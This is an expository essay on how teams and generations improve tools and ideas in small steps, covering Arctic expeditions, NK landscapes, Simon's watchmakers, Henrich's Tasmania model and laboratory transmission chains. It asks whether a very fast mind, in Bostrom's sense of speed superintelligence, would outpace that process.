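# Incremental Problem Solving by Teams and Generations, and Whether a Very Fast Mind Would Outpace It

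## What incremental problem solving is, and the question about a very fast mind

Incremental problem solving means reaching a solution through many small changes, keeping those that help. People developed most tools, machines and scientific theories largely in this way, passing each improved version to colleagues, pupils or children, who improved it further. The process has produced things that none of its contributors could have designed alone, but it is slow and often stops at a good solution rather than the best one. These limits raise the question of whether a very fast mind, one that thinks like a capable person but many times faster, would get further than generations of people working in small steps.

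### Explorers who lacked local knowledge

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna and their colleagues argue that inherited knowledge is important by pointing to cases in which able people lacked it. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes one such case, John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to find a sea route north of Canada. Ice trapped the two ships at King William Island in 1846. The crew had food for three years, a large library and a commander with Arctic experience. When the food ran short they set out on foot, and all of them died of starvation, scurvy and perhaps lead from the tins. The Netsilik, an Inuit people whose name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", had lived in that area for almost a thousand years.

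The fat came from animals that the sailors did not know how to catch. To catch a seal in winter, an Inuit hunter looked for a breathing hole under the snow and smelled it to check that a seal still used it. He felt out the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler, placed a bit of down over the opening, and waited without moving, sometimes for hours, until the down stirred. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He sought out the Netsilik and learned from them how to hunt seals, make skin clothing and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

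Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern, until Burke drove them away by firing his pistol. The three men then made their own cakes and ate their fill, but grew weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha made it safe by roasting the spores, grinding the flour with water and exposing the cakes to ash, according to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* Burke and Wills died of malnutrition, accelerated by vitamin B1 deficiency (beriberi), according to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*. King went back to the Yandruwandha, who fed him until help came. *Cultural Evolution* (Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2015) describes a case from a much milder place, where eight men escaped from a Tasmanian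 prison camp in 1822 and spent three months in green forest with a steel axe. They got their food by stealing from Aboriginal foragers and eating each other.

None of these cases was a controlled experiment. Poor leadership and planning also hurt Burke and Wills. Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed, on land where the Inuit lived in small groups, while Amundsen had six companions. Writers also probably remember the disasters better than they remember the castaways who coped. The cases therefore support a fairly narrow conclusion, that people of ordinary intelligence, hungry and with only a year or two to work, did not rebuild what the local people knew. They don't show how a much faster thinker would have done.

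### Variation, selection and inheritance

Chudek and Henrich work in cultural evolution, the study of how such knowledge changes over time. Researchers in this field divide the process into three parts: variation (different versions of a thing exist), selection (some versions are more likely to survive and spread), and inheritance (later versions take over features of earlier ones). The kayak keel of West Greenland, which Boyd and colleagues describe, went through this whole process at three scales.

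Inuit hunters could throw a harpoon over the bow of a moving kayak, but when they picked up a gun the kayak veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer first tried to solve this by trailing a line behind the boat. When that did not work, he fastened a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of a European ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and its fastenings tended to fail. Here the variations are Reimer's attempts, the selection is his judgement of each, and the inheritance is his memory of what he had tried.

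A group of younger hunters then copied Reimer, but their rudders were crude, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. This accidentally improved the design, because a kayak with a hidden rudder held its course well enough to shoot from. Hunters who noticed this kept the rudder there. A research team does something similar when its members try different things and everyone adopts what worked. Over the next 50 years, hunters made further small improvements that led to the modern keel. By then, older hunters were passing the design on to younger ones, many of whom had presumably never seen Reimer's first trials.

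People can improve a tool without understanding why a change helps. Chudek and colleagues imagine a young hunter who looks at the arrows of the three most successful hunters he knows and makes his own the average length of theirs. If everyone learns this way, and small copying errors keep the lengths varying, arrows drift towards the best length without anyone thinking about aerodynamics.

### What accumulates, and how people lose it

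Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, set four conditions: an individual does something new, others learn it, it improves performance, and the sequence repeats to produce further improvements. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but this habit fails the last condition because no further improvements follow. Homing pigeons meet all four conditions, since a chain of birds, each flying with a more experienced partner, found shorter routes than birds without such a succession. Many researchers reserve the term "cumulative culture" for socially transmitted knowledge that people have improved over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. This stricter definition matters more for the question about a fast mind because it covers only results that no single thinker of ordinary speed could reach.

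Accumulation depends on people retaining useful changes so that later changes can build on them, which is called the ratchet effect. The results, methods, notation, instruments and skills that one generation leaves to the next are its intellectual capital. Some of this capital exists only as the skill of particular people, and it can be lost when they die. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. The survivors went without the kayak, the fish spear and the bow for about 40 years, until migrants from Baffin Island brought them back. According to Boyd and colleagues, the Polar Inuit remembered all these tools but could not make them.

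Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that inventions are produced by a population of connected people, which they call the "collective brain". They hypothesize that a society doesn't need heroic inventors, just as a thought doesn't need one particular neuron. New ideas come from lucky accidents, from combining existing ideas and from incremental improvement. The rate of innovation depends on how many people can learn from one another, how accurately they copy, and how much they differ. For example, at least 22 inventors had worked on incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Darwin and Wallace, who reached natural selection independently, had both read Thomas Malthus on population and travelled among islands.

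Muthukrishna and Henrich concede that they rely on examples and that someone should count more systematically. Double discoveries are good evidence that no particular person was indispensable, but ability may still have been scarce. A great many people had read Malthus, and very few of them came up with natural selection.

In *Superintelligence*, a short essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) calls human brain power arguably the chief factor limiting the rate at which civilisation develops. If he is right, a faster brain would ease the main constraint. But under the collective brain hypothesis, a fast mind on its own lacks most of what makes people inventive. The disagreement is partly about causal understanding. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists it as an open question whether cumulative culture depends on reasoning about causes or merely benefits from it. The two views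 are easier to reconcile than they look, because a fast mind that began with everything people have written down would be closer to Amundsen's position than to Franklin's, although it would still lack whatever nobody had recorded.

### Good, but not the best possible

Small steps often lead to a solution that is merely good, partly because people stop looking. The economist Herbert Simon called it satisficing when people accept the first solution that is good enough instead of seeking the best. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described two ways to satisfice, which are to find the best answer to a simplified problem or a satisfactory answer to a more realistic one. He illustrated the first with a company whose orders fluctuate. The company can keep production and employment steady by holding stock, but stock costs money, and calculating the best balance was often impractical. Simon and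 his co-workers assumed that every cost was a quadratic function, one whose highest term is a square. The best rule is then a linear formula that uses only the expected level of sales, not the whole spread of possibilities. This rule is optimal for the simplified company but at best satisfactory for the real one.

How soon people settle therefore depends on how much time and effort thinking takes. Simon expected the recommended decisions to change as computers grew more powerful, and a fast mind would presumably search further than a person does before settling.

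The other reason is that a searcher who keeps trying can still get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. A walker in fog who only steps uphill will reach the top of some hill but can't tell whether another is higher. Some hills are also hard to find. Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016), in *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, distinguish wide peaks, where even a mediocre design gives a hint of which way is up, from narrow ones, where even a near miss gives no useful feedback.

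Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, offer the petrol car as a real case of a local optimum. In 1900 more than a third of the cars that American manufacturers built were electric. Henry Ford's Model T beat them on price and range from 1908, and electric cars largely disappeared from American roads for a century. Henrich and Muthukrishna think that closely connected populations are prone to this, because everyone adopts the early leader while the alternative is still immature. The case isn't settled, though. Nobody in 1908 had a battery to match a tank of petrol, and it is hard to know whether steady work on electric cars would have produced one much sooner. People can usually identify a local optimum only after someone has found a better solution.

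### Faster, better, or more

The mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge in 1993 were early to ask what would follow if machines out-thought people. Out-thinking people could mean thinking faster, thinking better or having more minds. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, separates these. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence manages intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people manage tasks that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. In Leo and Pablo's wording in *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom requires the collective form to vastly outstrip the performance of any current cognitive system across many very general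 domains. It would therefore have to vastly outperform today's scientific community.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, illustrates all three forms with Einstein. Quality is the gap between Einstein and a person of very low intelligence. The collective form is a team of Einsteins. The speed form is a mind that works out general relativity in an hour instead of a decade, nearly 90,000 times faster.

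A fast mind, in the strict sense, differs from an ordinary mind only in speed. Whether it outperforms a large number of ordinary minds depends on how much of the work can be split among people working at the same time and how much must be done in sequence. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finishes in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. A group also loses time to communication. This suggests that a fast mind could do whatever a comparable group could, except possibly where the group benefits from its members' different knowledge and approaches. A single fast mind would have to supply that variety itself by approaching the same problem differently at different times.

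A bottleneck is a step that limits the pace of a whole process, however fast the other steps become. A seal hunter on King William Island had to wait for a seal to surface before he could test a plan. If he had thought a thousand times faster, he could have considered far more plans while he waited, but he could not have tested them any sooner.

Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. Even so, an AI system that outdoes a research field may have done so through speed, sheer numbers or better ideas, and we can't tell which from its success alone.

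### What each kind of evidence can show

A researcher can use a formal model to prove that small steps get stuck under stated conditions and to see which condition causes this. Whether real problems meet those conditions is much less certain. Mesoudi and Thornton point out that Henrich's influential model of how small populations lose skills has only one skill and one fixed measure of success. Real inventions change what people want, as when the car opened up a new field of tyre design.

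Laboratory experiments are better for establishing causes because the experimenter decides how many people take part and who sees whose work. However, the tasks are small, such as building towers out of spaghetti or designing virtual fishing nets. Case histories follow real problems over decades, but historians tend to pick the ones that ended well, and no one can repeat the development of the steam engine with a faster inventor to compare the results.

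Statistics on papers and patents have a much wider scope. One study that Henrich and Muthukrishna cite found that more populous American counties produced more patents per person between 1880 and 1940. Economists also use these data to estimate research productivity, the rate of improvement in a technology or field divided by the research effort devoted to it. But patents are only a rough measure of useful ideas, and a fall in research productivity does not by itself show whether the problems got harder or the institutions got worse.

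All the people in these experiments, histories and statistics thought at human speed, so this evidence bears only indirectly on a very fast mind. It mainly concerns how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting. Theoretical arguments deal with the fast mind directly, but their conclusions depend heavily on what they assume about bottlenecks.

The closest thing to direct observation of a very fast mind is the record of AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools and sometimes exchanging messages with other agents. By 2026 AI systems were solving long-standing mathematical problems. Mathematics suits them unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, without waiting for an experiment. Their success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how they would do on problems that require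 drug trials or engine tests. AI systems also differ from a sped-up person because many copies of them can run at once and they have trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

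## Models of search by small steps

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge depends on "blind variation and selective retention". People produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, test them, and keep the successes. Campbell used "blind" to mean that a person is no more likely to think of an idea because it is right, which does not imply that ideas are random. Experts often go straight to a good answer because, in Campbell's view, they use shortcuts that are the stored results of earlier blind searches.

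Psychologists still disagree about whether people reach creative ideas by blind variation and selection. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, thinks both sides have failed to define their terms. He describes each idea by how likely the person was to think of it, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the person knew beforehand about its usefulness. A plumber who reaches for the right wrench has a "sighted" idea, because it was likely, useful and already known to be useful. A creative idea is also useful, but the person had little reason to expect that it would be. Blindness is therefore a matter of degree. Gabora (2013) objects that ideas do not compete side by side like animals of one generation. For example, each sketch Picasso made for *Guernica* changed how he judged the next one.

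Gabora's objection also applies to most formal models of search, because they fix the standard of success in advance.

### How a searcher gets stuck

Suppose a design consists of three yes/no choices, written as three digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. That makes eight possible designs, with these scores:

| Design | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
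| Score | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A designer starts at 000, which scores 2, changes one digit at a time and keeps a change only if it raises the score. Changing the first or second digit lowers the score to 1, while changing the third raises it to 3, so the designer moves to 001. From there the designer can go back to 000 or on to 011 (score 2) or 101 (score 1). All three score lower than 001, so the designer stops there and never reaches 111, which scores 5.

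The first two digits cause the trouble because, like a bow and an arrow, they help only when adopted together, and either one alone is a burden. A worse starting point can therefore lead to a better final design. A designer who starts at 100, which scores only 1, and always makes the best available change will go to 110 and then to 111, the best design. Six of the eight starting points lead there in this way, and only 000 and 001 fail.

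A designer could escape from 001 by changing two digits at once. Three digits give only three pairs to try, but 100 yes/no choices give 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 10^30 complete designs. Trying every design soon becomes impractical even for a very fast mind, because each extra choice doubles the number of designs. In the same time, a mind that works a million times faster than an ordinary one can exhaustively search designs with only about 20 more choices.

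The biologist Stuart Kauffman generalised this kind of landscape in the late 1980s. In his NK models, a design has N choices, and each choice's contribution to the score depends on its own setting and the settings of K others. A computer draws the contributions at random, and the score is their average. When K is 0, the choices don't affect each other, so the landscape has a single peak, which a designer can reach by settling the choices one at a time.

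When K is N − 1, every choice affects every other, and a designer can't use a design's score to predict the scores of its neighbours. Each design has N neighbours, so it has one chance in N + 1 of being better than all of them. The expected number of local optima is therefore 2^N/(N + 1). This is two for three choices, the same number as in the toy landscape (001 and 111), and almost 50,000 for 20 choices. Kauffman also found that the score of the typical local optimum falls as N grows, because a change that helps one part spoils others. When K is small but not 0, the better local optima tend to lie near one another, so a designer who finds one has some idea of where to look for the rest.

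An NK model shows that searchers who work hard and make no mistakes will still get stuck if their choices interact enough. It can't predict how often engineers or mathematicians will get stuck, because nobody can measure K for a steam engine or a theorem.

### Two watchmakers and a faulty safe

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) used a story about two watchmakers to explain how anyone completes something complicated. Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

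Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part that a watchmaker adds. Let E(n) be the average number of placements needed to get n parts together without a break. To get there, the watchmaker must first get n − 1 parts together and then place one more, and with probability p an interruption sends him back to the beginning. So E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p × E(n), which works out as

E(n) = ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p.

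With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, Tempus needs about 2.3 million placements for each watch. Hora makes 111 assemblies of ten pieces for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself). Each assembly takes about 10.6 placements, so he needs about 1,170 in total. Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long.

Simon estimated the ratio at 4,000. His figure is higher because he counted five placements for each of Hora's attempts, which is the average loss when the phone rings. But about nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and each of those takes ten placements. Counting them correctly roughly doubles Hora's work and halves the ratio. The correction doesn't affect Simon's point, and he warned readers against taking his figure literally when applying it to evolution.

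The result depends heavily on p. If the chance of an interruption is 0.1% instead of 1%, Tempus needs only about 1,720 placements and Hora about 1,120, so subassemblies matter much less. Working faster can lower p. If the phone rings at a fixed rate per hour, a Tempus who works ten times faster hears it a tenth as often for each part he adds. He needs far fewer placements and makes each of them faster, so he finishes more than 13,000 times sooner. However, if the interruptions are his own slips, p stays at 1% and he finishes only ten times sooner. For human researchers, retirement and death are like the phone calls. A mind that could do 60 years of a person's work in a month would have less need to leave its work in pieces that a successor could pick up.

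Simon also applied the story to problem solving, where a partial result that can be recognised as progress plays the role of a subassembly. He imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. But if a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the thief can solve one dial at a time and needs about 500. At one attempt per second, the faulty safe takes about eight minutes to open, while the working one takes over a trillion years. A thief who worked a million times faster would still need more than a million years to open the working safe.

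Simon pointed out that past experience, as well as clicks from the problem itself, can make people's search selective. Someone who has solved a similar problem can try the same route again, which shortens the search or removes the need for one. He thought that human problem solving, even at its most insightful, combined trial and error with these two kinds of selectivity. This is compatible with Campbell's theory if the experience itself came from earlier trials.

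The watch and the safe both divide neatly into parts. Simon argued that many real systems nearly do, and he compared them to a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions into cubicles. All the cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, while differences between rooms last for days, so each room behaves almost independently for a while. Engineers can improve one part of a machine separately only if it is similarly independent of the other parts. In the terms of the NK model, choices within a part may interact strongly as long as choices in different parts hardly interact.

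### Circuits made from earlier circuits

Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, used a simulation to test how much intermediate results matter. Their program began with a single component, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step it took up to 12 existing circuits, wired them together at random into a new circuit, and checked how well it met any of a list of needs, such as adding two numbers. If the new circuit met a need better than any earlier one, or equally well with fewer parts, the program kept it as a component for later circuits.

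With the full list of needs, the most complicated circuits the program produced within 250,000 steps included one that adds two 4-bit numbers. When Arthur and Polak restricted the list to needs that were useful for addition, the program produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and it is one of more than 10^177,554 possible functions with that many inputs and outputs, so random wiring would practically never have found it from scratch.

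The program succeeded partly by keeping circuits that were nearly correct. One of them got the two higher digits of a 2-bit sum right but the lowest digit wrong. The program then added a few components to fix that digit, which produced a working 2-bit adder.

Arthur and Polak then removed one intermediate goal, the full adder, which adds two bits and a carry. After a million steps the program had not found even a 2-bit adder. This is a small circuit, but there are about 281 trillion possible functions with the same numbers of inputs and outputs, and without the full adder the program had no sign that it was getting closer. The program also did less well when arbitrary functions of similar size replaced the intermediate goals. It made the most progress when a complicated goal could be reached by repeating simpler ones in a pattern.

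How much this says about human technology depends on where the intermediate goals come from. Arthur and Polak wrote the list themselves, knowing how engineers build adders. They argue that in real life economic and technical needs usually supply such goals, as when the demand for amplifying and generating waves produced devices that later made radar possible. But a halfway stage doesn't always have a use of its own. When it doesn't, running the same random search faster would help little, because the program had already used more than 15 times as many steps as the 8-bit adder had required. Understanding the problem would help much more, because a person who knows how to add on paper would think of the carry and could set the full adder as a goal even if nobody needed one.

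The simulation also makes it unrealistically easy to correct early choices. In some runs the program found a circuit for logical implication before it found the simpler one for negation, and it used implication in dozens of other circuits. It used implication less once simpler components became available. The program could replace a component everywhere at once without extra work. An engineering firm would have to redesign its products and retrain its staff, so it might well keep the inferior part.

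### Improving a technique and finding a new one

Each of these models has a fixed set of possible designs. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, argues that this leaves out the most important part of human invention. He uses "natural phenomenon" to mean any reliable effect in nature that people can use, such as a sharp edge cutting softer material or a bent branch storing energy. He distinguishes Type I changes, which improve a technique that relies on a given set of phenomena, from Type II changes, which bring in an additional phenomenon.

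Derex's example is the wooden spear. Chimpanzees make crude spears by biting the ends of branches, and they could presumably learn to bite better. But biting crushes and dampens the fibres, which limits how sharp even a skilled biter can make the point. A stone flake leaves the fibres dry and stiff, so it allows a sharper point. A very sharp wooden point breaks easily, which sets a new limit until someone hardens the wood in a fire. Each new phenomenon starts another period of Type I improvement, and the gains eventually stop again.

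The bicycle developed in a similar way. Riders pushed the earliest ones along with their feet. Pedals on the front wheel let them use leverage, and manufacturers then kept enlarging that wheel to gain more distance from each turn, until the machines became dangerously unstable. The chain drive solved this by making the distance per turn independent of wheel size.

Type I improvement needs very little understanding. Over several centuries the sound holes of the violin and its ancestors changed from circles to the shape of an f, which roughly doubled how efficiently air resonance produced sound. Derex cites a study that found this rate of change consistent with small copying errors and a preference for the louder instruments. Type II is often harder because a new phenomenon may be useless by itself. The ancient Greeks knew that rubbed amber attracts light objects, but electricity remained a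 curiosity until at least 1600 because people had to master many other phenomena before they could do much with it. An inventor who wants to use the springiness of wood gets no food from the effort until the bow works. The designer at 001 faces the same obstacle, because every route to 111 first makes things worse.

For this reason Derex thinks that Type II depends on abilities that Type I does not require, such as seeing an object as a means to a future end and being willing to give something up for an uncertain benefit. He also argues that a naive individual could in principle stumble on any Type I solution but would have effectively no chance of making a bow, because nothing would reward the intermediate steps. A fast mind would have an advantage here if it could work through those steps in thought instead of carrying them out. It would still have to know about the phenomenon the solution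 relies on, and people have often discovered phenomena by accident while doing something else. Early humans who kept fires, for example, may have noticed that heat hardens wood and makes stone easier to flake.

Arthur, in *Where Darwin doesn’t fit*, similarly points out that the jet engine did not come from a long series of changes to the piston engine, although both improved by small steps once they existed. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, also suggest that people can escape a local optimum by using something new in their surroundings. A new phenomenon adds designs to the landscape, so a former peak may now have higher ground next to it.

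Derex's distinction is useful but not always sharp. Whether a change uses a new phenomenon can depend on how finely one describes the phenomena, and a long series of Type I improvements, like the cost reductions that engineers plot as learning curves, may include many small discoveries that nobody recorded. As Type II improvements bring more phenomena into use, learners need more time to master what their predecessors knew. Derex cites models in which people eventually spend all their time learning and none inventing. People avoid this by dividing the knowledge among specialists. A mind that learned much faster could master more of it alone.

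### How many people it takes to keep a skill

Hora's subassemblies stay together when he puts them down, but a skill survives only if someone learns it. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) asked how many learners a skill needs to survive. His model has N learners with different levels of skill at, say, making nets. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but learners make different mistakes and try different things, so occasionally one ends up better than the person they copied.

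Henrich models the skill learners reach by copying as a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail towards high skill. The curve peaks a distance α below the skill of the person being copied, and α is larger for skills that are harder to copy. The parameter β measures how widely the learners' skill varies.

The equation follows from two properties of this curve. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak (0.577 is Euler's constant). And if N people's skills follow the curve, the best of them will be, on average, β ln N above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. If everyone copied the best person perfectly, mean skill would therefore rise by β ln N. In fact the average copy falls short of the original by α − 0.577β. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives

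change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Mean skill stays constant when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at a critical population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

The number of learners needed is about 615 if α/β is 7 and about 1,670 if it is 8. Each further increase of 1 in α/β multiplies that number by e, or about 2.7. Complex skills therefore need many more learners than simple ones.

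For example, if β = 1 and the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the gain per generation for a skill with α = 7 falls from 1.87 to 0.48, so people still improve but more slowly. For a skill with α = 8, a gain of 0.87 becomes a loss of 0.52. The same fall in population can thus leave people slowly improving at simple skills while they forget complicated ones.

The speed of thought does not appear in the equation. Faster learners would get through a generation sooner, but if there were fewer of them than the critical population, they would also lose the skill sooner. If every copy is exact, α and β are both 0, so the skill stays at the same level.

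### Tasmania and the islands of Oceania

Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People probably reached it on foot about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut it off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians on the other side of the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. The Rocky Cape site had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago, and bone tools disappeared soon afterwards. Fish bones disappeared from sites across the island at around the same time. European visitors reported that the idea of eating fish disgusted the Tasmanians.

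Stone tools, however, gradually improved, as the equation predicts for easier skills. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants, excludes children and older people, and assumes that men and women had separate crafts. He concludes that about 800 people could learn a given craft from one another.

Some archaeologists think instead that the Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth the trouble in a cold maritime climate. Henrich replies that Tierra del Fuego is colder and has similar animals, yet foragers there used bows, nets, barbed fishing spears and sewn bark canoes. Those foragers were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

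The anthropologist Dwight Read disagrees. *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (Read 2006) argues that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for how they used them, and that the Tasmanians more likely lost skills because they changed how they obtained food or which technology they used. It also separates physical skill from knowledge and accounts for the time it takes to become skilled. Thousands of years later, people who stopped practising a skill because it was no longer worthwhile will look much like people who had nobody good to learn it from.

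*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) disputes both the model and the evidence. In simulations, population size did not affect cultural complexity when learners copied the most common behaviour or only their parents, and it mattered only within a certain range of sizes when they copied people at random. Studies of small societies suggest that children mostly learn from their parents, so Vaesen and colleagues see no good reason to assume that everyone copies the most skilled people.

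Henrich had partly anticipated this objection. He showed that if people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in skill is multiplied by p but the critical population stays the same. This result assumes that children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. Henrich also thought that the studies favouring parental learning used poor methods, and he cited others that gave parents only a small role. So the disagreement is largely about how often people look outside their family for someone to learn from, and the studies do not settle it.

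On Tasmania, Vaesen and colleagues have the stronger case. According to them, bone points are the only artefact that the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which are harder to make. If difficulty had been the cause, the canoes should have gone first. The two sides disagree about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich calls crude rafts that women often had to swim alongside and pull. Several of the other losses on Henrich's list are inferences, as he acknowledges when he says that the Tasmanians had lost certain tools "or never developed" them. Some archaeologists, for example, doubt that the Tasmanians ever fished.

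Oceania offers a better test because it has many islands with different populations. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, counted the kinds of fishing tools used by ten societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations clearly tended to have more kinds of tools, but there were exceptions. The Trobriand Islands, with about 8,000 people, had 19 kinds, while Tikopia, with 1,500, had 22. Henrich also mentions that some societies in the region lost technology. The ancestors of the Torres Islanders in Vanuatu must have arrived in seagoing canoes, but by the early twentieth century the islanders had only flimsy bamboo craft.

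Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared the effect of population size on technology with that of at least one other factor, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two supported an effect of population size. One was Kline and Boyd's. The other was *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, in which population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools among 40 groups and 39% of the variation in the number of tool parts. Neither study took specialisation into account. A large society can support full-time blacksmiths, who get better through practice, and this would produce the same correlation without Henrich's mechanism. Read (2012) argues that even the Oceanian data do not support the model.

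Both positive results come from people who produced their own food. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* notes that the hypothesis may work better for such societies than for hunter-gatherers, although Henrich set out to explain a hunter-gatherer society. Laboratory tests of group size have given mixed results too. Henrich's equation correctly describes how a shrinking population could lose its hardest skills, but the evidence that this has happened is weak, and nobody has measured α and β for a real craft. It would therefore be a mistake to use a figure like 615 as the minimum size of a group that can sustain a technology.

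### When good communication makes a group settle too early

In Henrich's model, copying the best person can only help, because skill is a single number and the landscape has no false peaks. *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (David Lazer and Allan Friedman, 2007) models copying on a landscape that does have false peaks. It simulates 100 agents searching an NK landscape with N = 20 and K = 5. In each round, an agent copies the best solution among the agents it is connected to, if that solution is better than its own. Otherwise it changes one digit of its own solution and keeps the change if the score improves.

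Lazer and Friedman compared groups of agents connected in different ways. Groups in which every agent could see every other improved quickly and then stopped. Groups arranged in a line, where agents could see only their immediate neighbours, improved slowly but ended up with better solutions. On a landscape with only one peak, every group eventually reached the top, and poor communication only slowed the climb.

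Two designers on the three-digit landscape show how this happens. Ann starts at 000 with a score of 2, and Ben starts at 100 with a score of 1. If they can see each other's work from the beginning, Ben copies Ann's better design, and both move to 001 and get stuck at a score of 3. If they work separately for two rounds, Ann still ends up at 001, but Ben can go through 110 to 111, the best design, which Ann copies when they compare results. Ben's first design was worth keeping despite its lower score because it could lead to 111.

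Lazer and Friedman's result depends on how agents copy one another. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016), Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic confirmed that sparse networks do better when agents copy the best solution they can see, but found that well-connected groups do better when agents copy the most common solution among their contacts. Lazer and Friedman's result therefore gives a reason to let some scientists continue with an approach that currently looks worse, particularly when the parts of a problem interact strongly, but it doesn't show that scientists should talk to one another less.

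A single fast mind could do something similar by searching from many different starting points and comparing the results only at the end. On the three-digit landscape, a search that starts at a random point and always takes the best available change fails a quarter of the time. Five independent searches all fail about once in a thousand. This works only if the mind doesn't let its first answer influence the later attempts, which people find difficult. It also requires a quick way to score each design. Lazer and Friedman's agents had one, but a boatbuilder has to build each boat and sail it.

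## Laboratory experiments with groups and chains of people

In a transmission chain, each participant starts from the work of earlier ones, so researchers can simulate ten generations in half an hour. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett pioneered the method in 1932. *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Millen, 2008) used it to test whether simple objects improve as people hand them on.

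The participants, mostly students, built either a paper aeroplane or a tower of spaghetti and modelling clay. Each person watched others for five minutes and then built for five minutes, and a new person joined every two and a half minutes. For most of the session, two people built while two watched, and all four could talk. The experimenters kept every plane and tower on display, with the distance flown or the height written beside it.

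Each task had ten chains of ten people. The first plane in a chain flew 2.3 metres on average and the tenth flew 7.1 metres. Average tower height rose from 34 to 53 centimetres, although the difference between first and last towers was only just statistically significant. Raters who knew nothing about the chains judged planes from the same chain to be more alike than planes from different chains, which suggests that people were copying.

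But most people can fold a decent paper plane without help. Derex and Boyd (2015) point out in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* that experiments like this one did not clearly show chains producing anything that most individuals couldn't. Someone who folded ten planes in a row might have improved as much as the chains did, and Caldwell and Millen did not test this.

### A wheel that improved while understanding did not

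In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether people can improve a design without understanding it better. They built a less familiar object, a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, giving 12^4 = 20,736 possible wheels. Participants chose the positions on a computer, and an experimenter then set up the real wheel and released it.

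A wheel speeds up more easily when its weights are close to the hub, because this lowers its moment of inertia (its resistance to being spun). It also gets a better start when its centre of mass is high and on the downhill side. These two aims conflict, because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also raises the moment of inertia.

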